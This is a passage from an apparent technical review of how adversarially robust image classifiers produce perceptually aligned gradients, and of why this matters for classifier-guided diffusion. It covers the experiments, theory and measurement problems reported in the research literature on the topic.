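so it shrinks as the other classes lose probability. At $p(y\mid x)=0.99$, the weights in the sum add up to only 0.01. In the linear example, taking a class from 0.1% to 99% requires a rise of 11.5 in its score, or one and a half brightness levels per pixel value. Once the adversarial directions have supplied that, the gradient has nearly vanished and guidance stops, long before a snout or a new body shape could appear. Erratic gradients have a similar visible effect for another reason. A thousand steps in random directions take an image only about 32 times as far as a single step, and the denoiser removes much of what they add.

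Turning up the guidance scale, or rescaling every gradient to a fixed length as Augustin and colleagues did, keeps guidance pushing at full strength even when the classifier is practically certain. The added patterns then build up faster than the denoiser can remove them, and the image drifts away from anything in the diffusion model's training data, so the model's predictions become unreliable too. The picture ends up with artefacts or misshapen objects, or breaks down completely.

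*GradCheck* isolates the effect of gradient direction by rescaling both classifiers' gradients in the same way. At a strength that suited the noise-aware classifier, plain guidance by the clean-trained one gave an FID of 126.5, against 26.6 for the noise-aware one. Shen and colleagues saw milder damage when they steered an ImageNet model with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. Two existing methods sometimes produced badly shaped objects, which Shen and colleagues attributed to adversarial gradients. They scored the results with a larger CLIP network than the one used for guidance, because adversarial images could have scored well on the guidance network.

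Changing the guidance scale alone doesn't solve the problem, because the scale multiplies the visible and hidden parts of a gradient equally. A gradient with 33 times as much noise as visible weevil features keeps that ratio at any scale.

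## What do the gradients of adversarially robust classifiers show?

Adversarial training can change the ratio of visible to hidden features in a gradient, which a larger guidance scale cannot do. In 2018 and 2019, a group at MIT found that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the outlines of objects, and that following these gradients for many steps can turn an image of one kind of object into an image of another. They mostly used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and judged most of the pictures by eye. Later researchers found the same effect in other kinds of robust models, but tests with human participants showed that robust models still differ from human vision.

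### Gradients that trace objects

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained standard and robust versions of the same networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". They plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with no processing except clipping extreme values and rescaling for display. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object.

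A single gradient shows only where the network is sensitive. To see what larger changes look like, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD on test images, allowing far larger changes than in training. They raised the loss on the correct label without targeting a particular class. The table gives the maximum Euclidean length of the change, for pixel values from 0 to 1. The figure in brackets is the equivalent typical change per value on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels.

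| Dataset | Allowed change in training | Allowed change for the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 (14 levels) | 4 (36 levels) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 (1.4 levels) | 4.7 (22 levels) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 (0.7 levels) | 40 (26 levels) |

The results looked like noisy copies of the originals for the standard networks, but often like examples of another class for the robust ones. Blending the robust networks' results with the originals in varying proportions gave plausible intermediate pictures. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee this effect, because its objective doesn't cover changes of this size.

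The robust networks were less accurate on ordinary images, and Tsipras and colleagues argued that this may be unavoidable. In their simplified model, each input has one strong feature, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, which agrees with the label 95% of the time. It also has $d$ weak features, each with variance 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ depending on the label. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, averaging the weak features gives the right label 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.06 can reverse the sign of their means and cut accuracy to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95% accurate under the same attack, because a shift of 0.06 can't change that feature's sign.

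The accurate classifier's gradient is thus spread thinly across 10,000 weak features, while the robust classifier's gradient lies along a single strong one. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model any classifier with at least 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Where real data behave similarly, a robust classifier doesn't use some features that a standard one depends on, so its clear gradient can't show them.

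### Making pictures with a single classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate images without any generative model. They adversarially trained one ResNet-50 for each dataset, allowing changes of length 3 on ImageNet. To draw an image of class $y$, they solved

$$x=\underset{\lVert x'-x_0\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L(x',y),\qquad x_0\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu_y,\Sigma_y).$$

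For ImageNet, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the mean $\mu_y$ and covariance $\Sigma_y$ of the pixel values over the training images of class $y$. To keep the covariance matrix manageable, do this on images shrunk by a factor of 4.
2. Draw a random starting image $x_0$ from the Gaussian with this mean and covariance, and enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels. It is a blur of colours typical of the class.
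3. Compute the cross-entropy loss for class $y$, which is $-\log p(y\mid x)$, and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Move the image by a step of size 1 in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. If the image is now further than $\varepsilon=40$ from $x_0$, move it back to the nearest point within that distance.
6. Repeat from the third step, for 60 steps in all.

The results were varied and recognisable pictures of ImageNet classes, even though this classifier was only 45% accurate. Santurkar and colleagues scored the pictures with FID and with the Inception Score, an older measure that rises when the Inception network classifies each image confidently and the whole set covers many classes. Their Inception Score was 259, against 233 for BigGAN, the leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. Their FID was far worse than BigGAN's, at 36.0 against 7.4.

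The researchers' own explanation for the contradiction is that pictures made by following a classifier's gradient are essentially adversarial examples, which can transfer to the Inception network and make it more confident. A high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that such pictures look good. The method is now of historical interest as an image generator, because Dhariwal and Nichol's best guided diffusion model has a far lower FID.

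The starting image also accounts for part of the result, since it already contains the typical colours and layout of the class. Experiments that start from a photograph of a different class are better evidence about the classifier. Santurkar and colleagues trained robust classifiers to tell horses from zebras, apples from oranges, and summer scenes from winter ones, then used them to change photographs from one class to the other. The changes affected features closely associated with the class, such as stripes, colour and texture.

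Santurkar and colleagues trained most of their classifiers against changes of limited Euclidean length. When they instead limited the change to each pixel separately, the horse-and-zebra classifier appeared to associate "horse" with blue sky, and turning a zebra into a horse went wrong. The translation failed, but it revealed the kind of fault that someone inspecting a classifier wants to find. Santurkar and colleagues attributed the fault to the simplicity of the task, since a classifier that separates only two classes can often rely on the background.

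They used the same loss to repair images. For inpainting, they replaced a random square of 60 by 60 pixels with the image's average colour and minimised

$$L(x',y)+\lambda\,\big\lVert (x-x')\odot(1-m)\big\rVert_2,$$

where $x$ is the damaged image, the mask $m$ is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The second term penalises changes outside the square. Many of the repaired images closely resembled the originals. Some were plausible but different, and others were plainly wrong.

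For super-resolution, they enlarged a small image, then altered it to raise the probability of its class while keeping it close to the enlarged version. The results looked much sharper than ordinary bicubic enlargements, especially on the object itself. Yet on Restricted ImageNet images shrunk by a factor of 8, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, rose only from 21.30 to 21.53 decibels, which corresponds to about 5% less squared error. The classifier's gradient adds detail typical of the class, which may not match the original photograph.

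### Inside a robust network

A class score combines many internal features, and Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at these features directly. They studied the representation $R(x)$, the list of activations in the layer just before the class scores. Their first experiment started from one photograph $x_1$ and changed it until its representation matched that of another photograph $x_2$:

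$$\min_\delta\;\big\lVert R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\big\rVert_2.$$

With a standard ResNet-50, the image's representation came to match that of $x_2$, but the image usually still looked like $x_1$. With a robust ResNet-50, the image took on the main visible features of $x_2$, even when the search started from random noise or $x_2$ belonged to a class absent from the training data. Measurements with the length of $\delta$ limited showed that a small change to the image could bring the standard network's representation close to the target, whereas the robust network's could come close only after a change much longer than any used in its training.

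The second experiment maximised the activation of a single unit, using 200 gradient steps and no other constraint on the image. In the robust network, maximising a given unit produced the same recognisable pattern from different starting images, and the test photographs that most activated the unit also contained that pattern. Maximising one unit added stripes to the image, and maximising another added red limbs. The standard networks produced mostly meaningless patterns.

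People had long visualised standard networks by adding regularisation, such as random shifts of the image or a learned model of natural images. Engstrom and colleagues warned that this makes it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the regularisation. A diffusion model is a far stronger constraint than any they discussed, so their warning applies even more to it. Robust networks can be visualised without regularisation, but they are less accurate on unaltered images. On ImageNet, their robust ResNet-50 was right 57.9% of the time, against 76.1% for a standard one. Under attack with changes of length 3, the robust network was right 35.2% of the time and the standard one 0.1%.

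### Robustness without adversarial training

These results left open whether the effect comes from robustness in general or from adversarial training in particular. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which produces a robust classifier in a different way. One takes an ordinary network $f$, adds Gaussian noise to the image many times, and averages the network's outputs:

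$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

The noisy copies of two nearby images follow almost the same distribution, so the averages can't differ much, whatever the network does. This gives a mathematical guarantee. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the averaged probabilities of the two leading classes, no change shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

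can alter the predicted class, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.05$, the guaranteed distance is 0.73. In practice, one can only estimate the averages from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Kaur and colleagues smoothed a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. Averaging over noisy copies of the input guarantees a degree of robustness that training on noise alone does not. To move a photograph toward a target class, they took 300 gradient steps, staying within a distance of 40 from the original. At each step, they averaged the gradient of the target class's raw score over 20 noisy copies. The photographs took on features of the target class, as they did with an adversarially trained network, while a standard network only made them grainy.

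With noise of $\sigma=1$, the method tended to produce one coherent object, while at $\sigma=0.25$ it scattered parts of the object across the image. Images generated from a blurred start, in the manner of Santurkar and colleagues, often had parts that didn't fit together, as in a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. Raising the averaged raw score gave better pictures than lowering the cross-entropy loss of the smoothed classifier. However, the robustness guarantee doesn't strictly cover the averaged raw score, because it applies to averaged probabilities, which can't exceed 1, and raw scores have no upper limit.

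### How much robustness is enough?

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* that a small amount of robustness has a visible effect. They trained five copies of a network on CIFAR-10, each with a different limit on how far the attack could change any colour value, and measured accuracy under ten-step PGD attacks.

| Largest change in training | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy, changes up to 4/255 | Accuracy, changes up to 8/255 |
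|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

Even the network trained on changes of 1/255 had gradients that followed the object. Large attacks on the adversarially trained networks turned a cat into a dog, a frog into a deer and a truck into a car, while the same attacks on the standard network only added noise.

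Aggarwal and colleagues present this as alignment in models that aren't very robust. That is fair by the standards of security research, but even the weakest of these networks is much more robust than the standard one, which an attack of 4/255 fools almost every time. The experiment shows that slight robustness can be enough for alignment, but not that alignment can occur without any robustness. It also shows that alignment doesn't have to reduce accuracy, at least on CIFAR-10.

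More robustness isn't always better. When Aggarwal and colleagues used heatmaps to locate birds in photographs, the standard network's box overlapped the true one sufficiently in 60.4% of cases, compared with 77.9% for the network with the mildest adversarial training and 69.9% for the one with the strongest. However, *MAGIC* (2022), which describes image synthesis with a mildly robust, or "quasi-robust", classifier, reports that gradients gain structure as the training perturbation grows.

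### Transformers and vision-language models

The early networks were convolutional and learned from class labels, but perceptually aligned gradients don't require either. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) studied CLIP, which encodes images with one network and text with another, and scores a match by the cosine similarity of the two codes. In their main experiments, the image encoder was a vision transformer, which divides the image into square patches. They plotted the gradient of the similarity between an image and a caption. The standard encoder's gradient had no visible relation to the caption and showed the grid of patches.

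To make the image encoder robust, the researchers altered each training image to lower its similarity to its caption, then trained the encoder to raise that similarity again. They kept the text encoder fixed. Because earlier evidence suggested that small perturbations are enough, they limited each change to a length of 1.5, or about one brightness level per colour value. Brief training on eight graphics processors produced gradients that visibly matched the captions. Randomised smoothing of the original encoder also helped, but less.

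Ganz and Elad then put the new encoder into CLIPDraw, an existing program that adjusts a set of curves to raise CLIP's score for how well the drawing matches a caption. CLIPDraw normally needs random image augmentation, because without it the drawings score well but don't look like anything. With the robust encoder, CLIPDraw made recognisable drawings without augmentation. Ganz and Elad could also use the encoder to produce images from captions through gradient steps on the pixels alone.

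*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares the same kind of model with human judgements of which images look most alike. A robustly tuned CLIP transformer matched these judgements 91.1% of the time, against 85.1% for the original. Under attack, its accuracy fell to about 71%, and the original's to almost zero. This is evidence that distances between a robust encoder's codes correspond better to human perception, but it doesn't test the gradients.

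*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that follow a face recognition model's gradient to reconstruct the face of a person in its training data. More robust models generally had more recognisable gradients, and the gradients of adversarially trained models traced the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. A gradient that helps people understand a classifier may therefore also help an attacker recover private images from it.

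Researchers now adversarially train classifiers purely for their gradients, as in *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a paper on generative models related to diffusion. The paper justifies this partly by citing Kawar and colleagues' mistaken claim that adversarial training stops gradients from varying arbitrarily. The observations of Tsipras and colleagues, which it also cites, are a better justification. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) also uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks, to measure how far apart two images are.

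### Measuring alignment

Most of this evidence comes from researchers inspecting images by eye. This is quick and suits the purpose, since a visualisation has to make sense to a viewer. But the researchers knew which class to expect, and people recognise a dog in a blurry image more easily when they know it is meant to be one. Santurkar et al. and Kaur et al. did choose many of their examples at random, so they did not show only the best ones.

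The term "perceptually aligned" can describe a gradient that traces the object already in the photograph or one that adds features of another class when followed for many steps. Diffusion guidance towards a chosen class depends on the added features, so a clear outline in a single gradient plot is only indirect evidence that a classifier will guide well.

Gradients can also be compared numerically with a reference, which needs no human viewers and can cover thousands of images. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) used a diffusion model's score as the reference and found that robust models' gradients resemble it more than standard models' do. However, the score points towards natural images in general, while by Bayes' rule the gradient of an ideal classifier is the difference between the score for one class and the score for all images.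 High similarity to the general score therefore shows that a gradient looks natural, but not that it shows the right class.

There is also no single correct reference gradient. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found that training classifiers to match reference gradients made them more robust, but acknowledged that many different gradients at the same image could count as aligned. Suppose the reference adds regular stripes to a horse and a classifier's gradient adds the same stripes shifted by half a period. Every light stripe then falls on a dark one, so the cosine similarity is $-1$, the worst possible value, although both patterns look equally like a zebra.

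Testing whether people can recognise the result avoids both problems, if the participants don't know the answer in advance. But such tests are slow and expensive, and the finished picture also depends on the starting image and any diffusion model used to generate it, so a recognisable zebra doesn't prove that the classifier relies on stripes.

### Where robust models still differ from people

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, ran a recognition test on images much like the reconstructions of Engstrom and colleagues. They recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one layer, then used gradient descent to change white noise until it produced nearly the same activations. The result is a *model metamer*, an image that the network can't distinguish from the photograph at that layer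 or any later one. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of unrelated images did and the network assigned both images the same class.

Participants saw each image briefly and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For ten standard vision networks, people recognised metamers from later layers less often, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last layers, where many metamers looked like noise. Adversarial training and certain changes to network design made metamers more recognisable. But for every network Feather and colleagues tested, people still recognised late-layer metamers much less often than natural images.

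The metamer results are compatible with the earlier findings about gradients, because a gradient shows which changes affect a network's output, while a metamer shows how much can change without affecting it. If the output doesn't depend on the overall arrangement of an animal's limbs, the gradient won't correct a bad arrangement, even though every feature it adds may look right. The overlapping solar dishes of Kaur and colleagues may be an example. A picture made with a robust gradient can therefore show what affects a classifier's output without showing which features have no effect.

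Feather and colleagues also found that some changes to a network made its metamers more recognisable to people without making the network more robust to attack, so recognisability depends on more than robustness. How well other networks recognised the metamers was a good predictor of how well people did. This suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences for reasons specific to that network, not because the task requires it. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a large comparison of vision models, similarly concludes that the relationship between robustness and similarity to human vision depends on the kind of similarity.

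*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) extends the comparison to the whole set of inputs that a network assigns to a class. It measures the angles between the main directions in which these inputs vary and those in which natural images vary. For standard networks, the two sets of directions aligned no better than chance. Alignment increased with robustness, but even for the most robust networks it was only slightly above chance. Most of the inputs that a robust classifier labels as dogs may therefore look nothing like dogs, even if following its gradient from a photograph produces a recognisable one.

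## Why does robustness align gradients with human perception?

The definition of robustness partly explains this alignment. If no small change to an image can alter a classifier's output, any change that does alter it must be large, and large changes are usually visible. But a visible change can still be meaningless, like heavy static, so this doesn't explain why following a robust classifier's gradient toward "zebra" adds stripes to a horse. Researchers have looked for the rest of the explanation in the distance between images and the classifier's decision boundary, the shape of the set of natural images, and the idea that a classifier is also a rough model of what images look like. Ganz and colleagues tested the connection in reverse by training classifiers to have aligned gradients and then measuring their robustness.

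### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, started from a classifier so simple that robustness and alignment are the same number. It has two classes and a linear score $S(x)=w^{T}x$, and it chooses the class by the sign of the score. Its *decision boundary* is the set of images with a score of zero. The shortest change that alters the answer runs straight to this boundary, and its length is

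$$\rho(x)=\frac{|w^{T}x|}{\lVert w\rVert}=\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the image $x$ and the weights $w$. The weights are also the classifier's gradient, so the same formula measures how closely the gradient resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues call this resemblance the *alignment*. For an image of a given length, the classifier is most robust when its gradient is a copy of the image, or of its negative.

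The model with one visible and one hidden direction shows the effect. An average image of the first class lies at $x=(1,\ 0.03)$, and the most accurate classifier has the gradient $(1,\ 33.3)$. The distance to its boundary is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1\times1+0.03\times33.3}{\sqrt{1^2+33.3^2}}\approx0.06,$$

and the gradient is at an angle of about 87 degrees to the image, so the two have almost nothing in common. A classifier that uses only the visible direction has the gradient $(1,\ 0)$. Its boundary is at a distance of 1, about 17 times as far away, and its gradient is within two degrees of the image.

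Deep networks don't obey this equality. Their layers add constants, called biases, which move the boundary without changing the gradient. For networks built from ReLU units, whose scores are linear within small regions, Etmann and colleagues proved that each class score splits exactly into two parts:

$$S_c(x)=x^{T}\nabla S_c(x)+\beta_c(x),$$

where $\beta_c$ collects the contribution of the biases. They then estimated the distance to the boundary from the scores and gradients at $x$ alone. If $i$ is the predicted class, $j$ the class with the nearest boundary, and $g=\nabla S_i-\nabla S_j$, this estimate satisfies

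$$\tilde\rho(x)\ \le\ \frac{|x^{T}g|}{\lVert g\rVert}+\frac{|\beta_i-\beta_j|}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

A robust network must therefore have a gradient that resembles the image, or a large contribution from the biases, and the bound doesn't determine which. The first term also depends on how the image is encoded as numbers, because subtracting the average brightness from every pixel changes $x$ but not what the picture shows.

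To test the connection, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with seven settings. They made the networks robust by penalising large gradients, without using adversarial examples. Median alignment rose steadily with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. For individual images, alignment and robustness were closely correlated on MNIST, but none of the ImageNet networks showed a visible correlation. Etmann and colleagues attribute this difference to the stronger nonlinearity of the ImageNet networks.

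The ImageNet average is also weaker evidence than it looks. The product $x^{T}\nabla S$ was positive about as often as it was negative, so the gradient resembled the negative of the image about as often as the image itself. The rise in median alignment reflects only a wider spread around zero. With more than two classes, a gradient's resemblance to the object already in the picture is only indirect evidence that the gradient adds features of another class.

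For one kind of robust network, theory predicts that the gradient points towards another class. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes networks that are *1-Lipschitz*, meaning that the output never changes by more than the length of the change to the input. The training loss comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, and it pushes the outputs for two classes as far apart as the 1-Lipschitz limit allows. In the ideal solution, each image has a partner in the other class, and the output changes at the maximum rate along the straight line between them. A smooth function under this limit can change at the maximum rate only along its gradient, so the gradient must point at the partner.

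In networks trained with an optimal transport loss, the gradient at an image points towards a paired image from another class. *Sparks of Explainability* describes this partner as the closest real example of another class, but the pairing minimizes the total distance across all pairs, so an image's partner can be further away. This result explains why these networks have meaningful gradients, but ordinary adversarial training doesn't use this loss. Moving in a straight line from one photograph to another also only cross-fades them, so going from a horse to a zebra would overlay a faint zebra instead of adding stripes to the horse.

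### Changes that leave the set of natural images

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* bases its explanation on the set of natural images, which make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. Turning an object or changing the light gives another natural image, while adding static doesn't. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju assume that natural images lie on a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. At each image $x$, let $P$ be the projection onto the directions along this surface and $P^{\perp}$ the projection onto the directions perpendicular to it, called *off-manifold directions*.

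They define two properties of a model $f$ with a single output, such as one class probability. The model is *off-manifold robust* to degree $\rho_1$ if, for random noise $u$,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+P^{\perp}u)-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le\rho_1.$$

Its gradient has *on-manifold alignment* to degree $\rho_2$ if

$$\frac{\lVert P^{\perp}\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\le\rho_2.$$

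The first ratio divides the model's response to the off-manifold part of the noise by its response to all of the noise. The second is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. Smaller values are better for both, and the two are equal for very weak noise. A small change $u$ to the input changes the output by about $u^{T}\nabla f$. If $u$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change in output is $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$. Keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise gives $\sigma^2\lVert P^{\perp}\nabla f\rVert^2$, and $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio.

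The theorem is therefore close to a restatement, since a gradient points along the manifold exactly when the model is insensitive to small changes that lead off it. It doesn't explain why on-manifold gradients look meaningful or why robust training produces them.

For the first, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju turn to the *Bayes-optimal* classifier, the ideal one that outputs the true probabilities. They note that the manifold of photographs is too broad for their purpose, since a gradient that rearranged the clouds behind a dog would also stay on it. They therefore split each image with a mask into a *signal*, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a *distractor*, which is statistically independent of the class. If all classes are equally common, the ideal gradient is

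$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y)-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid c).$$

The distractor contributes the same vector $d(x)$ to every gradient on the right, because it doesn't depend on the class. The probabilities sum to 1, so its total contribution is $d(x)-d(x)=0$. The ideal gradient therefore lies on the *signal manifold*. The paper's hypothesis is that gradients look right to people exactly when they lie on this manifold.

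The two-direction model is a counterexample to this hypothesis. Both of its directions carry information about the class, so the ideal gradient $(1,\ 33)$ lies entirely within the signal, yet almost all of it is invisible. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are also part of the signal. The hypothesis works only if informative features are visible, or if the manifold excludes all directions in which images barely vary.

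The second reason concerns training. Adversarial attacks and penalties on the gradient treat all directions alike, so it's surprising that they should favour those along the manifold. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju explain this with the penalty on gradient length, which splits into two parts:

$$L+\lambda\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2=L+\lambda\lVert P\nabla f\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert P^{\perp}\nabla f\rVert^2.$$

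The model needs some slope along the manifold to tell the training images apart, so shrinking the middle term raises the classification loss $L$. The training images never differ in off-manifold directions, so training can remove the last term first without raising $L$. This is exact in a linear model. If a pixel is black in every training image, its weight has no effect on the training loss, so the penalty drives the weight to zero. This argument is not a rigorous proof for deep networks.

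This argument doesn't cover non-robust features, which a classifier gives up at a cost in accuracy because the attacks reverse them during training.

### When more robustness makes gradients worse

To test these ideas, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju trained many copies of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different strengths of several robustness methods, including a penalty on gradient length, training on noisy images and adversarial training. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder that compresses each image from 3,072 values to 128. They then added noise of a fixed length along the estimated manifold or away from it and measured how much each network's probabilities changed. The networks fell into three groups.

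| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | stronger than to on-manifold noise at first, then falling | roughly constant | high | look like noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | weaker than to on-manifold noise | roughly constant | still good | follow the object |
| Excessive robustness | weak | falling | falling steeply | less aligned again |

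The pattern was similar across the training methods and fits the argument about the penalty. Training first removes the off-manifold response, which contributes little to classification, and only then the response that classification depends on.

They used a diffusion model's score as the reference for the gradients. They measured the resemblance with LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they cause in an older network, AlexNet, and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. On CIFAR-10, across ten random seeds, the resemblance grew with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declined. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, it also declined once the networks became excessively robust. On full-size ImageNet, where they used existing robust networks, it grew with robustness.

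A more robust classifier doesn't necessarily have better gradients. The extreme case is a classifier that gives the same probabilities for every image. No attack can change its answer, but its gradient is zero everywhere. In the bird-locating test of Aggarwal and colleagues, the most robust network wasn't the best either. The classifier trained against the largest changes is therefore not always the best choice when its gradients are what matter.

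On CIFAR-10, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju compared the sum of all class gradients with the score for images in general, and then the gradient for one class with the score for that class. The results of the two comparisons did not differ qualitatively, which supports the suspicion that the measure mainly reflects how natural a gradient looks. They also used the gradients of raw class scores (logits), and training does not fully determine those gradients.

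A smaller experiment tested the distinction between signal and distractor. Each image contained an MNIST digit with a letter "A" above or below it. The letter was the same in every image, so only the digit was useful for classification. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This is encouraging for visualisation, where the gradient should not change an irrelevant background. But real backgrounds are often relevant, and Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju point out that with many varied classes there may be no distractor at all, in which case even the ideal gradient would highlight the whole image.

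*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* uses the signal manifold as a possible explanation for why attackers can reconstruct training faces more easily from robust models. Its supporting pictures show gradients from a single run of the attack, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

### The classifier as a model of images

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, proposed a different reading of the class scores. Usually the softmax turns them into probabilities of classes, but one can also use them to define a joint probability density of images and classes:

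$$p_\theta(x,y)=\frac{e^{S_y(x)}}{Z},\qquad p_\theta(x)=\frac{\sum_c e^{S_c(x)}}{Z}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Nobody can compute it in practice, but it doesn't depend on the image, so it vanishes from every gradient. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the softmax, so this interpretation leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. In physics terms, $-S_y(x)$ is an *energy*, and images with low energy are probable.

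Under this reading, the gradient of a raw class score has a clear meaning:

$$\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x,y)=\nabla_x S_y(x).$$

Following this gradient makes an image more probable under the classifier's implied density. If that density resembled the real one, the result would look like a real image of the class. But standard training never fits $p_\theta(x)$ to anything, so there is no reason to expect a resemblance. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained their model, JEM, on the joint density as well as on the labels. JEM could classify images and also generate them nearly as well as the dedicated generators of the time.

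Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, argued that adversarial training shapes the density as a side effect. An energy-based model normally learns by lowering the energy of real images and raising the energy of images it generates. In adversarial training, PGD searches near a real image for images with high energy for the correct class, and the weight update then lowers their energy. Over many updates, real images come to lie in a broad basin of low energy. When Zhu and colleagues plotted the energy around a CIFAR-10 photograph, the standard classifier had a steep slope there, with the lowest energy some distance from the photograph, so moving downhill would lead away from real images. The adversarially trained classifier had a smoother and lower energy surface.

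Their account makes several predictions about generating images. One is that raw class scores should work better than the usual loss, which contains an additional term:

$$-\log p(y\mid x)=-S_y(x)+\log\sum_c e^{S_c(x)}.$$

Reducing the last term makes the image less probable under $p_\theta(x)$, regardless of its class. When Zhu and colleagues dropped this term, they got better pictures of ships from the same robust classifier. Kaur and colleagues had already found that using raw scores gave the same advantage with smoothed classifiers.

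They also predicted that training on random noise should give a network some ability to generate images, because noise also reaches points of high energy, though less efficiently than an attack. They trained networks with noise of strength 8/255, 16/255 and 24/255, and all were about equally accurate on clean images. Objects in the generated images were hard to recognise with the weakest noise, but some cars, birds and ships were clearly recognisable with the strongest.

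Finally, an attack that targets the energy directly, combined with training on the joint density, should generate better images than ordinary adversarial training. This method, JEAT, raised the Inception Score on CIFAR-10 from 7.50 to 8.80 and lowered FID from 60.9 to 38.2. But JEM reached 8.66 and 38.4 with very little robustness. Under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255, its accuracy was only 6.11%, compared with 30.55% for JEAT. Fitting the density apparently matters more for image quality than high robustness does. JEM isn't a case of generation without any robustness, however, since Aggarwal and colleagues found aligned gradients in a network that did even worse under a similar attack.

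Zhu and colleagues also report a score-matching measure, which should be lower when the gradient of the energy $E(x,y)=-S_y(x)$ is closer to the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\lVert\nabla_xE(x,y)\rVert^2-\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2E(x,y)\big)\Big].$$

The energy's variation near real images fell from 6.97 for the standard classifier to 2.83 with adversarial training, 0.330 for JEM and 0.023 for JEAT. But an energy that did not depend on the image at all would score 0, better than all four. The figures are therefore good evidence that the energy becomes flatter near real images, but not that its gradient points in the right direction.

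More fundamentally, adversarial training can't determine the density $p_\theta(x)$. Adding the same function of $x$ to every class score doesn't affect training, but it can change $p_\theta(x)$ arbitrarily. Measurements by Zhu and colleagues agree with this. During adversarial training, updates consistently lowered the energy of attacked images for the correct class, but the energy of an image regardless of class rose and fell without a clear trend.

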